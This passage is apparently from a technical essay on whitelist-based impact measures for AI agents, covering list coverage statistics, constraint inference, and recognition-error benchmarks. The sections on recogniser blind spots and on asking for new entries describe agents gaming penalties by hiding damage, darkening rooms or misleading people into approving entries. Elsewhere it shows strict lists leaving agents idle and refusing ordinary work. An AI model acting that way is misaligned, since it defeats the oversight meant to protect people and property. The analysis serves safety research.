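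The estimate also assumes that the agent will work in conditions like those in the recordings and that the recorded changes were benign. A list learned in kitchens may lack 6% of kitchen changes but most garage changes. Accidents are often types seen only once, so a few of the 12 types seen once may be accidents that should not be on the list.

The 92% figure also assumes that the changes within a task are independent. If the 40 changes are eight kinds of change, each made five times, there are only eight chances to hit a gap in the list, and the figure falls to 39%. The estimate gives the total probability of the missing types but not how many there are. The 6% could come from a single common type, which one more entry would cover, or from sixty rare types, which would need sixty entries.

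### Requiring several sightings

A designer can keep some accidents off the list by adding an entry only after several sightings, but rare, harmless changes then stay off it for longer. Good–Turing estimates also apply to this rule. Suppose φ₂ types were seen exactly twice and φ₃ exactly three times. If the rule requires two sightings, the list misses about (φ₁ + 2φ₂)/n of future benign changes, and requiring three adds 3φ₃/n.

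Suppose that the 200 transitions include nine types seen twice and six seen three times, and that cups break once in every 500 changes, as before.

| Sightings required | Benign changes not covered | Ten-change task meets a gap | Cup to shards gets on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 46% | 33% |
| 2 | 15% | 80% | 6% |
| 3 | 24% | 94% | 1% |

The protection weakens as the recordings accumulate. There is a 91% chance that a cup breaks at least twice in 2,000 transitions, so a fixed threshold of two would hardly help. The designer would have to raise the threshold as the data grows. The sightings should also come from separate recordings, since one dropped tray of glasses can produce six sightings at once.

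Frequency is a poor guide to harm, since people break cups more often than they replace boilers. It would probably be better to use the count to decide which types a person should check. In this example, a reviewer would need to check only 12 types, keeping the harmless ones and rejecting the accidents, and the uncovered share would stay near 6%.

### Asking for new entries

Some gaps in the list will appear only after training, when the agent is in use. Turner proposed that the agent ask permission to add a transition if its absence from the list blocks many good plans. To do this, the agent must be able to predict the transitions those plans would cause. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's system similarly asks its user about a small number of features outside its list.

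Turner required the agent to be indifferent to whether the person approves the extension, so that it has no reason to manipulate them. Suppose a plan is worth 4 points with permission and the best alternative is worth 2. If an honest description has a 50% chance of approval and a misleading one has a 90% chance, an agent that maximises expected reward will mislead the person, because doing so raises its expected reward by 0.8 points.

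He did not say how to make an agent indifferent. The obvious method, giving the agent 2 points for each refusal so that both answers are worth 4, has a flaw. An agent that never asks gets only 2, so it would gain by asking about any high-reward plan, however outrageous, and collecting the points for the refusal. It might be safer for a separate program to read the log of blocked plans and send the requests, with approved entries applying only to later tasks whose rewards don't count in the agent's present decisions.

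Turner also expected people to approve some entries by mistake, even with great care. He wanted the agent to notice when an outcome might not be what they intended, and to check first. To do this, the agent needs some understanding of what people want, which a whitelist alone does not provide.

### Inferring limits from demonstrations

Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning have studied the related problem of inferring from demonstrations what the demonstrator was avoiding. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses safe demonstrations, a model of how the system moves, and an objective that scores each route. Its method generates routes that score better than the demonstrated ones and treats them as unsafe, because a good demonstrator would otherwise have taken them. Here, a route's absence from the demonstrations counts as evidence that it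 is unsafe, because the method can calculate what the demonstrator would have gained by taking it.

Most of this work, unlike a whitelist, allows anything it doesn't prohibit. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the usual aim is to find the smallest set of prohibitions that accounts for the expert's behaviour. These methods generally require a known reward, because many combinations of reward and prohibition could produce the same behaviour.

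Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expressed this reasoning in terms of probabilities. They assume a demonstrator takes a route ξ with probability proportional to e^R(ξ), where R(ξ) is the route's total reward, so routes with higher reward are exponentially more likely. Prohibiting some routes makes the remaining ones more probable. The best prohibition therefore removes as much probability as possible without ruling out any demonstration.

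In the earlier vase example, the straight route scores 4 and the detour 2. If these are the only routes and both are allowed, a demonstrator takes the detour 12% of the time. The probability of ten detours in a row would then be less than one in a billion, so seeing ten is strong evidence that something forbids the straight route. A demonstrator would choose a third route scoring −6 only about once in 25,000 times even if it were allowed, so its absence from ten demonstrations is almost no evidence that it is forbidden.

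If Scobee and Sastry's method could prohibit any combination of states and actions, it would fit the demonstrations best by forbidding everything that nobody demonstrated. They regard this solution, which is in effect a whitelist of actions, as trivial and avoid it. Their method adds one simple prohibition at a time and stops when the next would improve the fit too little. They prove that the chosen prohibitions remove at least 63% as much probability as the best possible set of the same size. This guarantee covers how well the prohibitions explain the demonstrations, so an agent that obeys them may still break a real prohibition that the method missed.

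They tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. The prohibitions it found were real, but it missed a forbidden diagonal move that led away from the goal, because demonstrators would rarely have chosen that move anyway. They also tested it on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. The method correctly placed an obstacle in the middle of the floor, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others. The method learns a limit only if every demonstration respects it, so one violation can remove a prohibition, much as one accident adds an entry to a whitelist.

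In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a more cautious method, closer to a whitelist. They describe each demonstrated policy by its expected totals of features such as speed or time spent too near another car, with later steps discounted. Each safety constraint sets an upper limit on a weighted sum of these totals. The learner is not given the weights, the limits or the demonstrators' goals.

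Lindner and colleagues' method allows any policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones. If one safe driver has totals of (2, 8) and another has (6, 4), a policy with (4, 6) must also be safe, because the average of two sums below a ceiling is also below it. They also prove that this is the largest set anyone can guarantee is safe, since any policy outside it would break some possible set of limits that all the demonstrators respected. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) applies a similar standard to individual states, counting a state as guaranteed safe only if it is safe under every constraint consistent with the demonstrations.

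The proof assumes safe demonstrations and exact feature totals. When the totals are estimates, the guarantee weakens to a high probability that no limit is exceeded by more than a chosen margin, and it can require a lot of data. With ten features, three limits, 200 demonstrated policies, a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, the formula requires about 47,000 recorded runs of each policy for 95% confidence.

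In their experiments, the method worked well with far less data. Across 100 random 10-by-10 grid worlds, it always returned safe policies, while methods that inferred a reward from the demonstrations did not. In a driving simulator, it learned from left and right turns at a junction and then drove straight on safely. It needed about 200 demonstrations to do this well. With fewer, the search sometimes found no policy in the safe set, so the car defaulted to standing still before the junction.

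More recent methods try to use demonstrations more efficiently. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) have the learner choose the start and goal of each new demonstration to make it as informative as possible, and they report more accurate constraints than with random choices. Someone building a whitelist could likewise request videos of situations the list covers poorly. The Good–Turing estimate would then no longer apply directly, because the recordings would not be a random sample of the agent's future work.

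Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, explicitly trade caution against reward, accepting some potentially unsafe steps if they make high-reward behaviour much more likely. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, return to the idea of the higher-reward route that nobody took. Their method doesn't need a ready-made model of how the system moves. It learns one from safe expert data, makes small random changes to the expert's actions, and simulates the results. If a changed sequence earns more than the expert's, the method treats it as forbidden. They prove that such a sequence must break a limit if the expert is perfectly optimal and the simulation is exact, though they don't expect either condition to hold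 fully in practice.

On four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden regions averaged 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.425 for the main existing method. On five simulated robots, agents trained with the inferred limits spent 34.6% to 96.8% fewer time steps in violation than with that method, which also learned from 200,000 transitions of possibly unsafe behaviour. The agents still broke the limits, and one four-legged robot did so on about 15 of every 1,000 steps, down from 82.

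| Method | Treatment of behaviour nobody demonstrated | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner's whitelist | Penalised | Every recorded change is acceptable | None |
| Scobee and Sastry | Allowed, unless a prohibition would explain its absence | Known reward, no violations in the demonstrations | Close to the best explanation of the data |
| Lindner and colleagues | Excluded, unless it averages demonstrated behaviour | Safe demonstrations, known features | Every allowed policy is safe |
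| Zhang and colleagues | Allowed, unless it resembles simulated behaviour that pays better | Known reward, near-optimal and safe experts | Only for perfect experts and simulations |

Turner's method needs the least information about the demonstrator, who can be clumsy or slow so long as nothing unacceptable happens to an object. Its entries also carry over easily to new places, unlike a ban on entering one square of floor. A list that omits the transition from vase to shards protects vases wherever the system recognises them. But a list of object transitions can't express limits on speed, distance or time spent somewhere, which fit naturally into the method of Lindner and colleagues.

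## How recognition errors affect the penalty

The recogniser that supplies the class beliefs will sometimes make mistakes. If it reports a change that did not happen, the agent receives an undeserved penalty. If it misses a change that did happen, the agent can do damage without being penalised. Most ways of reducing one of these errors increase the other.

### False changes and missed changes

Suppose a robot has 50 objects in view for 1,000 time steps, and the recogniser has a 0.1% chance of reporting a false change for each object at each step. It would report about 50 false changes over the task. At 5 points each, the penalties would total about 250 points, while the reward for delivering a box is 10 points.

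Good behaviour won't spare the robot these charges, because they also arrive while it stands still. They affect its choices all the same, since a longer route leaves more time for them. Let d be the probability that the recogniser notices a real breakage, f the false-change rate per object and step, N the number of objects in view, k the extra steps in a detour, and c the reward that the detour costs. If every reported change counts as one full unit of penalty, the agent takes the detour when

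β(d − kNf) > c

In the earlier vase example, the detour takes two extra steps and loses 2 points, so with perfect recognition any penalty weight β above 2 is enough. With 50 objects and a false-change rate of 0.1%, kNf is 0.1 and β has to exceed 2.22. If the recogniser also detects only half of all breakages, β has to exceed 5.

A detour of 20 extra steps adds one false penalty on average, which is as large as the penalty for breaking the vase. No penalty weight β will then make the agent take the detour, because raising β increases the false penalties as well as the true one.

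A higher weight can make up for missed changes only if the recogniser misses them at random. If it never detects when clear glass breaks, d is zero for glass, and the agent can break any amount of it without penalty, however high the weight is.

A designer could require stronger evidence, for example by penalising a change only if it appears in two consecutive frames. If errors in successive frames were independent, this would reduce the 50 false penalties to about one in every 20 such runs. They usually aren't independent, because a reflection that causes an error in one frame is probably still there in the next. The rule would also miss real changes that the camera captures only briefly.

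### Turner's grid worlds

Turner tested the method against noisy recognition in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, none larger than 5 by 5 squares. He rewarded two agents for reaching a goal square as quickly as possible and set no explicit penalty for breaking objects in the way. One agent used ordinary Q-learning, and the other added a whitelist.

Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward it can get by taking action a in state s, and after each step it moves the estimate towards what it has just observed:

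Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

r is the reward received, γ is the discount factor, and α sets how far each observation moves the estimate. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. The whitelist agent uses the same algorithm, except that r is the task reward minus the penalty.

Neither agent had a camera, so Turner simulated the recogniser. He drew its confidence in each object's true class from a normal distribution with mean 0.8, cut off at 0 and 1. He tested eight levels of noise, varying the standard deviation from 0 to 0.175 in steps of 0.025.

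At every noise level, the ordinary agent broke more than 80 objects across the 100 worlds and always reached the goal. The whitelist agent broke almost none. At noise levels Turner called reasonable, it finished every world without side effects. It failed in more worlds as the noise increased, but never in more than 10.

Noise made the whitelist agent fail some of its tasks but break hardly any objects, which a designer would prefer to the reverse. The results don't show why it failed. The remaining false penalties may have outweighed the reward for reaching the goal, or the noisy rewards may have made the Q values harder to learn.

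The simulated recogniser was also fairly accurate. Even at the highest noise level, it would have given the true class a probability below 50% in only 4% or 5% of readings. Its errors came from a fixed distribution, so the agent could not find and exploit conditions that made recognition worse, although many such conditions exist with a real camera.

Small worlds also keep false penalties rare. Five objects watched for ten steps give 50 chances of a false change, compared with 50,000 for the robot above. The worlds contained no other people, so the agent caused every change. The sample of 100 worlds is small, and finding no damage in any of them is still statistically compatible with damage in about 3% of worlds.

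### Discounting shifts that look like noise

Without some correction, noise of this size would have dominated the penalty. In a world with only two classes, vase and shards, breaking a vase lowers the belief in "vase" from 0.8 to 0.2, a shift of about 0.6 in probability. At the highest noise level, two successive readings of an unbroken vase differ by about 0.17 on average. If the whitelist includes neither vase-to-shards nor shards-to-vase, looking at the vase for four steps incurs a larger penalty than breaking it.

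Turner therefore reduced each penalty according to the probability that the shift in belief came from noise. Bayes' rule gives a way of calculating that probability. Let p be the share of steps in which an object really changes, L₁ the probability of seeing a given shift after a real change, and L₀ the probability of seeing it from noise alone. The probability that the change is real is then

p L₁ / (p L₁ + (1 − p) L₀)

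The agent pays the size of the shift multiplied by this probability. Here are two shifts, with invented likelihoods and p set at 1%:

| Shift in belief | L₁ | L₀ | Probability that it is real | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.1% | 83% | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 1% | 50% | 0.02% | 0.00001 |

The discount keeps most of the penalty for the sudden breakage and removes nearly all of it for the flicker. But if an agent does the same damage in twelve steps of 0.05, its total penalty is about 0.0001, some 4,000 times smaller than for doing it at once. Without the discount, the twelve steps would add up to the same 0.6.

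Turner listed "time step size invariance" among the unsolved problems, meaning that the penalty should not depend on how many time steps a change is spread over. He saw that an agent could escape the penalty by letting its side effects unfold slowly. The agent could do this without planning to. For example, a robot that drags a heavy box along the same strip of floor every day gradually wears the boards away, and training doesn't discourage it.

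He thought the problem would disappear for an agent with no noise in its beliefs, and he presumed that an advanced agent would keep its beliefs accurate. That may be true of the agent's own beliefs. But the problem remains if the designer has frozen the recogniser to protect the list from changes in the agent's ontology, because a frozen recogniser doesn't become less noisy.

Comparisons over longer periods would help more. The average of 100 independent readings has a tenth of the noise of a single reading, so comparing this week's average with last month's would reveal the worn floor. It would also pick up ripening fruit, fading paint and anything the people in the house had changed, so the designer would need a way to exclude them.

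### Objects out of sight

When a vase leaves the camera's view, the system can keep its last belief about the vase and compare it with its belief when the vase reappears, but only if it recognises the vase as the same object. If the system applies the penalty only when the agent sees the vase again, the agent can avoid the penalty by never going back into the room. A fixed camera that the agent doesn't control would remove that incentive.

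Trackers still have trouble with objects that go in and out of view. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model from Meta that finds every object matching a short phrase, such as "striped cat", outlines each one and follows it through a video. *When Predicting Nothing Beats SAM 3* (Hong, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested that model and ten other trackers on 200 videos whose target objects are out of view most of the time. In the harder half, the target appears in about a fifth of the frames. SAM 3 marked the target as present in 20% of the frames where it was absent, and missed it in 11% of the frames where it was visible.

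The title of Hong and colleagues' paper refers to a flaw in the standard score, which gives full marks for a blank answer whenever the object is absent. On the harder videos, a program that never outlines anything scored 80.0, while SAM 3 scored 78.7. Hong and colleagues proposed a score that measures overlap across the whole video, on which the blank program gets 0 and SAM 3 gets 56.0. This matters when choosing a recogniser for a whitelist, because the blank program would never report a change and the agent would never receive a penalty.

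An object's return is harder for a tracker to handle than its absence. *MOSEv2* (2025), a large collection of difficult videos, has a separate score for clips in which a target comes back, which excludes the target's first appearance. *VOS-Agent* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) won that summer's tracking contest on these videos with 69.8 points out of 100 overall, but only 34.9 on returning objects. SAM 3 alone scored 62.5 overall and 25.3 on returning objects.

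Much of the difficulty came from tiny objects, which may cover only a few pixels, and from objects that look alike. Wu and colleagues used a second tracker for the tiny objects and had a language model describe what distinguished a target from its neighbours, such as a logo or printed text. Six matching wine glasses have no such marks. If a robot breaks one and the tracker switches to the glass beside it, the record shows an intact glass both before and after, so the robot receives no penalty.

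Household robots would face this problem constantly, because they leave rooms and return to them all day. In *Toward Open-World Video Segmentation over Long Horizons*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) tested systems that must find all the objects in a long indoor video on their own and recognise them on later visits. On 142 videos from the ScanNet collection, their system scored 18.4 out of 100, and the better of two earlier systems scored 11.5. These scores understate how well the systems track objects, because the measure also drops when a system treats the parts of a chair as separate objects.

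In one video, the camera leaves a seating area, passes some doors and a vending machine, and comes back. One of the earlier systems gave the seats new identities when the camera returned. The other gave a single identity to different sofas, the vending machine and a stretch of corridor, so a whitelist agent using it would have been penalized as if it had turned a sofa into a vending machine.

### How well current systems recognise changes

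Even naming the objects correctly is hard. Carion and colleagues built a benchmark with 207,000 different phrases. Their main score, out of 100, combines how accurately a model decides whether an object is present with how well it outlines each one. On images, SAM 3 scored 54.1 and people scored 72.8. On three sets of videos, SAM 3 scored between 30.3 and 50.8, while people scored between 53.1 and 71.2.

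People score well below 100 partly because the phrases are ambiguous. For example, annotators can reasonably disagree about whether a "mirror" includes its frame. The same ambiguity affects a whitelist, because the supervisor who approves an entry and the recogniser that applies it may draw an object's boundary differently.

According to *STATUS Bench* (2025), vision-language models are proficient with objects and actions but still struggle with object states, which can differ subtly and by degrees. The benchmark consists of image pairs with descriptions of how an object changed between them. Earlier video benchmarks tested only part of what a whitelist needs. According to *Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations*, VOST covers tracking objects while people transform them, and HowToChange covers locating the initial, transitional and end stages of a change. VOST-TAS, which *Efficient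 Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations* (2026) uses for its tests, adds 108 labelled changes in 57 videos, but all of them involve an object coming apart.

Two benchmarks from November 2026 come closer, since they also cover objects being put together and check which objects took part. *Tracking Objects Through Assembly and Decomposition* presents 97 videos with 302 changes, such as a photograph going into a frame, and ATLAS, a system that detects them. ATLAS looks for objects that emerge partway through a video. It also runs the video backwards, so an assembly looks like an object coming apart. A vision-language model then checks each suspected change and corrects its timing.

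Of the changes ATLAS reported, 77.4% fell within half a second of a real change, and it detected 57.9% of the real changes. When the objects and their names also had to be right, these figures fell to 48.2% and 36.1%. The checking step reduces false reports but makes ATLAS miss slightly more real changes. Without it, ATLAS detected 62.9% of the real changes, but only 64.6% of its reports were correctly timed.

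In a simpler approach, the language model GPT-4.1 was given sampled video frames and asked what had changed, and SAM 3 then tried to locate the objects GPT-4.1 named. This approach timed the changes better than ATLAS but usually failed to locate the right objects, so it got only 11.3% of changes entirely right. A whitelist could perhaps tolerate these location errors for a change like vase to shards, unless the designer wants different penalties for different vases.

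*Taking Apart and Putting Together* tests a system called TIPO on 50 videos with 256 changes. TIPO checks every frame for tracked outlines that have split or merged, and shows the most likely cases to a vision-language model. With SAM 3 as its tracker, it recorded 44.7% of the real changes with the right timing and objects, and 49.0% of its reports were correct. Splits are unreliable evidence because a hand holding a pen, for example, divides the pen's outline in two while the pen stays whole. Reporting every split and merger produced 900 changes on VOST-TAS, which has 108 real ones.

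The paper also reports that an older method found fewer changes when used with a stronger tracker, because the method starts looking for missing parts only when the tracker loses the object, and the stronger tracker lost objects less often. Its combined score fell from 12.5 to 3.3. A designer who upgrades one component of a recogniser therefore needs to measure the whole recogniser's false and missed changes again.

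Precision and recall convert roughly into the errors a whitelist would inherit. For every 100 real changes:

| System and what had to be right | Recorded correctly | Missed or misrecorded | Wrong reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, timing | 58 | 42 | 17 |
| ATLAS, timing, objects and names | 36 | 64 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 with SAM 3, timing | 65 | 35 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 with SAM 3, timing, objects and names | 11 | 89 | 71 |
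| TIPO with SAM 3, timing and objects | 45 | 55 | 47 |

A whitelist agent relying on one of these systems would escape the penalty for between a third and two thirds of the damage it did, excluding the system that rarely finds the right objects. If the misses were random, the penalty weight in the vase example would have to rise from 2 to about 3.5 when ATLAS is judged on timing, or to 5.5 when it is judged on all criteria.

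False reports would be at least as troublesome. TIPO produced roughly three a minute, or nearly 200 an hour, over about 37 minutes of test video. The agent would be penalized for each one unless the reported change happened to be on the whitelist. The videos show people busily handling objects, and a quiet room would probably produce fewer false reports per hour. But it would also contain far fewer real changes, so a larger share of the penalties could be mistaken.

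Both systems are also slow for use while an agent is working. ATLAS uses video from after a change as well as before it, and TIPO with SAM 3 processes 2.4 frames per second from videos recorded at 10 to 20 frames per second. The delay matters little if the designer calculates penalties afterwards from recordings of training runs.

A purpose-built recogniser might do much better. The benchmarks allow almost any object, whereas a robot in one kitchen needs to recognise only a few hundred classes. Carion and colleagues left food and drink out of SAM 3's training, then added food and drink examples that AI models had labelled and checked. With enough of these examples, the model did about as well as it did with labels that people had helped to make. ATLAS also relies on GPT-4.1, which newer models far outperformed by the time its results appeared. Nobody has yet measured how much a narrow set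 of classes and a better language model would reduce recognition errors for a whitelist.

### The agent's incentive to find blind spots

All these figures come from videos of people who were not trying to fool the recogniser. An agent that maximises reward minus penalty scores higher whenever it finds damage that the recogniser misses. One critic of Turner's post argued that impact measures go wrong when an agent optimises them very hard, because it can find clever ways to keep its measured impact low, and that whitelisting had the same kind of problem. In a later exchange, a participant thought it relatively benign if a whitelist blocked useful plans, since the agent could ask for permission, but worried more about an intelligent agent avoiding penalties through allowed transitions or technicalities of object recognition.

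Suppose 200 damaging plans would each bring more reward than the best harmless one, and the recogniser consistently misses the damage in 1% of plans like these. The chance that it misses at least one of the 200 is 87%, and if it does, an agent that searches them all will choose a damaging plan. With ten such plans, the chance is only 10%. The same recogniser is much less safe with an agent that can consider more plans. ATLAS missed 42% of changes, and at that rate the chance is 93% with only five plans.

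The agent can learn to exploit recognition errors without knowing that it is deceiving anyone, because training reinforces whatever brought more reward. If the robot is penalised for breaking glasses on the table but not behind the sofa, it will learn to be careful only at the table. It may also learn to cause recognition errors. For example, if the whitelist lets it switch off a lamp, it could darken the room so that the recogniser detects no changes and no penalty applies. Or it may do damage that resembles a whitelisted change, so that the recogniser misclassifies the damage as permitted.

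Adding a second recogniser would help if the two failed independently. Two systems that each miss 1% of the damaging plans would together miss one in 10,000, and the chance that at least one of the 200 plans went undetected would fall from 87% to 2%. But existing recognisers are not that independent. ATLAS, TIPO, the winning entry on MOSEv2 and the long-video system of Su and colleagues all use some version of Meta's SAM models, so all four may miss an object that SAM misses.

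A person who inspects the room afterwards would miss different changes. They would notice the glasses behind the sofa and the worn floorboards, but not an erased hard drive. Inspecting one job in 20 and multiplying the penalty for any damage by 20 gives the same average penalty as inspecting every job, as long as the agent can't tell which jobs the person will inspect.

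## Lists that forbid too much and lists that allow too much

Even with a perfect recogniser, an agent will behave badly if its list is wrong. If entries are missing, the agent avoids useful work. If entries are too broad, it does harm without being penalised. The two faults have different symptoms, and most fixes for one make the other slightly worse.

### A robot that will not grind wheat

Suppose a designer gives a robot a sack of wheat and 10 points for each loaf of bread it bakes. The robot has to grind the wheat, which can't be undone. If the list lacks the transitions from grain to flour, flour to dough and dough to bread, each loaf incurs three penalties. At a penalty weight of 6, baking a loaf scores −8 and doing nothing scores 0, so the robot does nothing.

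The plainest sign that a list is too strict is an idle agent. Other signs are long detours around trivial changes and repeated refusals of ordinary work. These signs can all have other causes, so it's worth training the same agent with the penalty weight set to zero and logging the penalties it would have received. If this agent is idle too, the fault lies in the task reward or the training. If it does the task, the log shows which penalties were holding the other agent back. Penalties concentrated on a few sensible changes, such as grain to flour, suggest missing entries, while penalties scattered over absurd ones, such as sofa to vending machine, suggest recognition errors.

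Testing possible entries one at a time can mislead the designer. Adding only the grain-to-flour entry raises the score for baking from −8 to −2, but the robot still does nothing. The designer has to add at least two of the three entries before the robot's behavior changes.

Some permissions also need many entries. Letting the robot repaint tiles from any colour to any other takes 20 entries for five colours and 90 for ten. If the recordings show only 30 of the 90, the robot might paint a red tile blue but refuse to paint it green, and its owner couldn't see why.

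### Tiles and traffic lights

The system could infer the other 60 entries from the 30 it has. But Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, warned in a comment on Turner's post that a system able to do this might also infer that it is allowed to turn green traffic lights red.

Repainting a tile and changing a traffic light can involve the same colours, but drivers act on the colour of the light. A list of object changes doesn't record what people do with objects, so it can't distinguish the two changes. A rule that also allowed the reverse of every allowed change would do more damage, because it would let an agent that may mend vases break them.

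A designer could avoid the 90 entries by merging the colours into a single class, "tile". Repainting a tile would then not count as a transition, so it would need no entry. But the agent could then repaint any tile, including the red ones it was supposed to walk around in Turner's example of reward hacking.

Turner was prepared to "bite the paintbucket" and do without the missing colours, though he was unsure how much it would matter. In the same discussion, he described the whitelist as a conservative boundary that excludes some good outcomes and, he hoped, many more bad ones. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* expresses the same preference about a different impact measure. In its example, the designers of a factory robot can tolerate it pacing the floor but not destroying what the real task depends on.

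That seems right for a factory robot, up to a point. But a strict list may not stay strict, because an owner tired of refusals may start approving whatever the robot asks for.

### Harm that costs the agent nothing

A loose list is harder to notice, because harmful changes that are on the list leave no penalties in the log. For example, a cooking video can add the transition from egg to cracked egg. This is harmless in a kitchen, but a robot stacking shelves in a shop could drop a tray of 30 eggs to save itself a step and receive no penalty, because the entry doesn't specify where the eggs are or who owns them.

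Whitelist entries don't limit how many times an effect may occur. A robot that is allowed to cut a flower for a vase may also cut a thousand and strip a public garden. Each cut exactly matches the recorded transitions, and the harm comes only from the total number.

The designer can look for signs that a list allows too much by counting the changes the agent makes without penalty and comparing the counts with the recordings. If nobody in the recordings cracks more than six eggs in an hour and the robot cracks thirty, someone should investigate. The comparison won't catch a change that does harm the first time, such as cracking one egg that belongs to somebody else.

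### Chains of allowed changes

Turner said that two allowed changes in a row amount to one allowed change. Shah objected that the middle step might be hard for the agent. Whether the agent uses the chain depends on how hard that step is.

Suppose the list allows a red wall to become bare and a bare wall to become blue, but doesn't allow a red wall to become blue directly. A robot that loses five points for a change not on the list and one point for each extra step will strip the wall before painting it if stripping takes fewer than five steps. If stripping takes more than five, the robot will paint over the red and take the penalty. A robot without paint stripper can't use the allowed route.

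Turner agreed. He said he had been thinking of people's preferences, since someone who accepts both steps shouldn't object to the whole change happening over time. This is often true of paint, but not when something important happens between the steps. For example, a whitelist might let an office assistant open letters and shred opened letters. Together, these two entries would let it shred the morning's post unread. In the recordings, somebody read each letter before it was shredded, but the list doesn't include this step because reading a letter doesn't change its class.

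Adding the combined entries automatically, as Shah suggested, takes roughly a billion simple steps for 1,000 classes, which an ordinary computer can easily do. It would also solve the tile problem, because ten entries that form a ring, from red to orange and so on back to red, imply all 90.

Traffic lights also change in a cycle, so a light that works normally supplies the entries green to amber, amber to red and red to green. Combining these produces the other three possible changes, including green straight to red, which is Shah's dangerous entry. This happens even if the computer never generalises from one colour to another. Combined entries should therefore go to a person for approval, like any other new entry.

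### Whether a missing entry can cause harm

Turner claimed that an incomplete whitelist "means missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior". This holds in the simplest cases. If the whitelist omits "wheat to flour", the agent leaves the wheat unground, which harms no one.

Leaving a change off the whitelist can lead the agent to choose a worse plan, because the omission lowers the score of every plan that includes that change and makes the other plans relatively more attractive.

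A whitelist might omit a change that would have prevented an accident. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, observe that doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot but will probably cause a crash if the agent is driving on a highway. A self-driving car, for example, might be able to avoid a pedestrian only by driving through a hedge. If damage to hedges isn't on the list, an absolute ban on unlisted changes rules out the swerve. A penalty allows it, but if every unlisted change gets the same penalty, damaging the hedge counts as heavily as injuring the pedestrian.

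A list can also permit the first half of a job but not the second. Suppose a plumbing video stops early, so the list includes the change from a sealed pipe to an open one but not the reverse. A robot whose task ends when the new valve is in place will open the pipe, fit the valve and leave the pipe leaking, because sealing it would incur a penalty.

One commenter on Turner's post doubted that whitelisting avoids offsetting, since that depends on whether the list includes the task's important long-term effects, such as longer lives after a cure. Another imagined an agent that cures a fatal disease and then kills the patient, because a living patient would cause many unlisted changes. If all unlisted changes are penalized equally, killing the patient can incur the smaller penalty, since the death counts once while 40 cups that the patient would have broken count 40 times. Turner thought the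 problem would go away if the agent no longer had a reason to prevent changes made by others.

Even if the list correctly omits the change from vase to shards, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. In the vase example, a 5-point penalty was enough to justify a detour that lost the robot 2 points. But suppose the robot makes 100 deliveries along the same route. Breaking the vase on the first trip incurs the 5-point penalty once and saves 2 points on every trip, or 200 in all. Ignoring discounting, the penalty weight must exceed 200 to protect the vase, and the robot would then lose that much for each false report from the recogniser.

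Missed opportunities can also be serious. Turner listed as one of the method's problems that it might leave people stuck in a future that is tolerable but worse than it could be. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans give the example of an agent that finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide alongside its other work. The agent should capture it, but an impact measure would discourage this.

### A penalty or a ban

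An absolute ban would protect the vase however many deliveries the robot makes. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), use one. They sort the features of the environment into those the agent may change, those it must not change and those it doesn't know about, and it has to treat the unknown ones as forbidden. The agent chooses x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s, so as to

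maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), with x(s, a) = 0 wherever a forbidden or unknown feature has changed

The other constraints make x consistent with how the environment works. No reward r, however large, can buy an exception.

In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in an office. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes involve moving a box or opening an inner door, and the slowest route shown goes around all the boxes but still requires opening the door. If the robot may open the door but knows nothing about the carpet or the boxes, it takes the slowest route. If the carpet and the door are both off limits, it cannot reach the switch.

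Turner saw this rigidity as a flaw in the method. He wrote that such an agent "would do literally anything to prevent unknown effects". His own agent could weigh an unknown effect against a large reward and still act when no perfect outcome was available. That flexibility also lets his agent break the vase on a busy delivery route.

A strict ban works badly when effects are uncertain. If a robot has a 1 in 10,000 risk of knocking something over on each trip, a strict ban rules out every trip, while a penalty weight of 5 lowers the expected score by only 0.0005 points. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, suggest replacing the limit of zero with a higher one when the effects of actions are uncertain. A ban based on beliefs about an object's class would need such a limit anyway, because those beliefs always shift slightly, even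 for a vase that nothing has touched.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans explain that the penalty weight can act as a Lagrange multiplier, a number that turns a limit into a penalty. With the right weight, a penalized agent behaves like one that obeys the limit. On the delivery route, any weight above 200 works like a ban. Bans and penalties differ most when every useful plan breaks the rule, because a ban then stops the agent, while a penalty lets it choose the violation with the smallest penalty.

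It would make sense to ban the few changes nobody would trade for any reward, such as injuring a person, and to penalize other changes that are not on the whitelist. The designer still has to write a short list of forbidden effects, but forgetting one is less dangerous when the penalty covers it.

### Choosing the penalty weight

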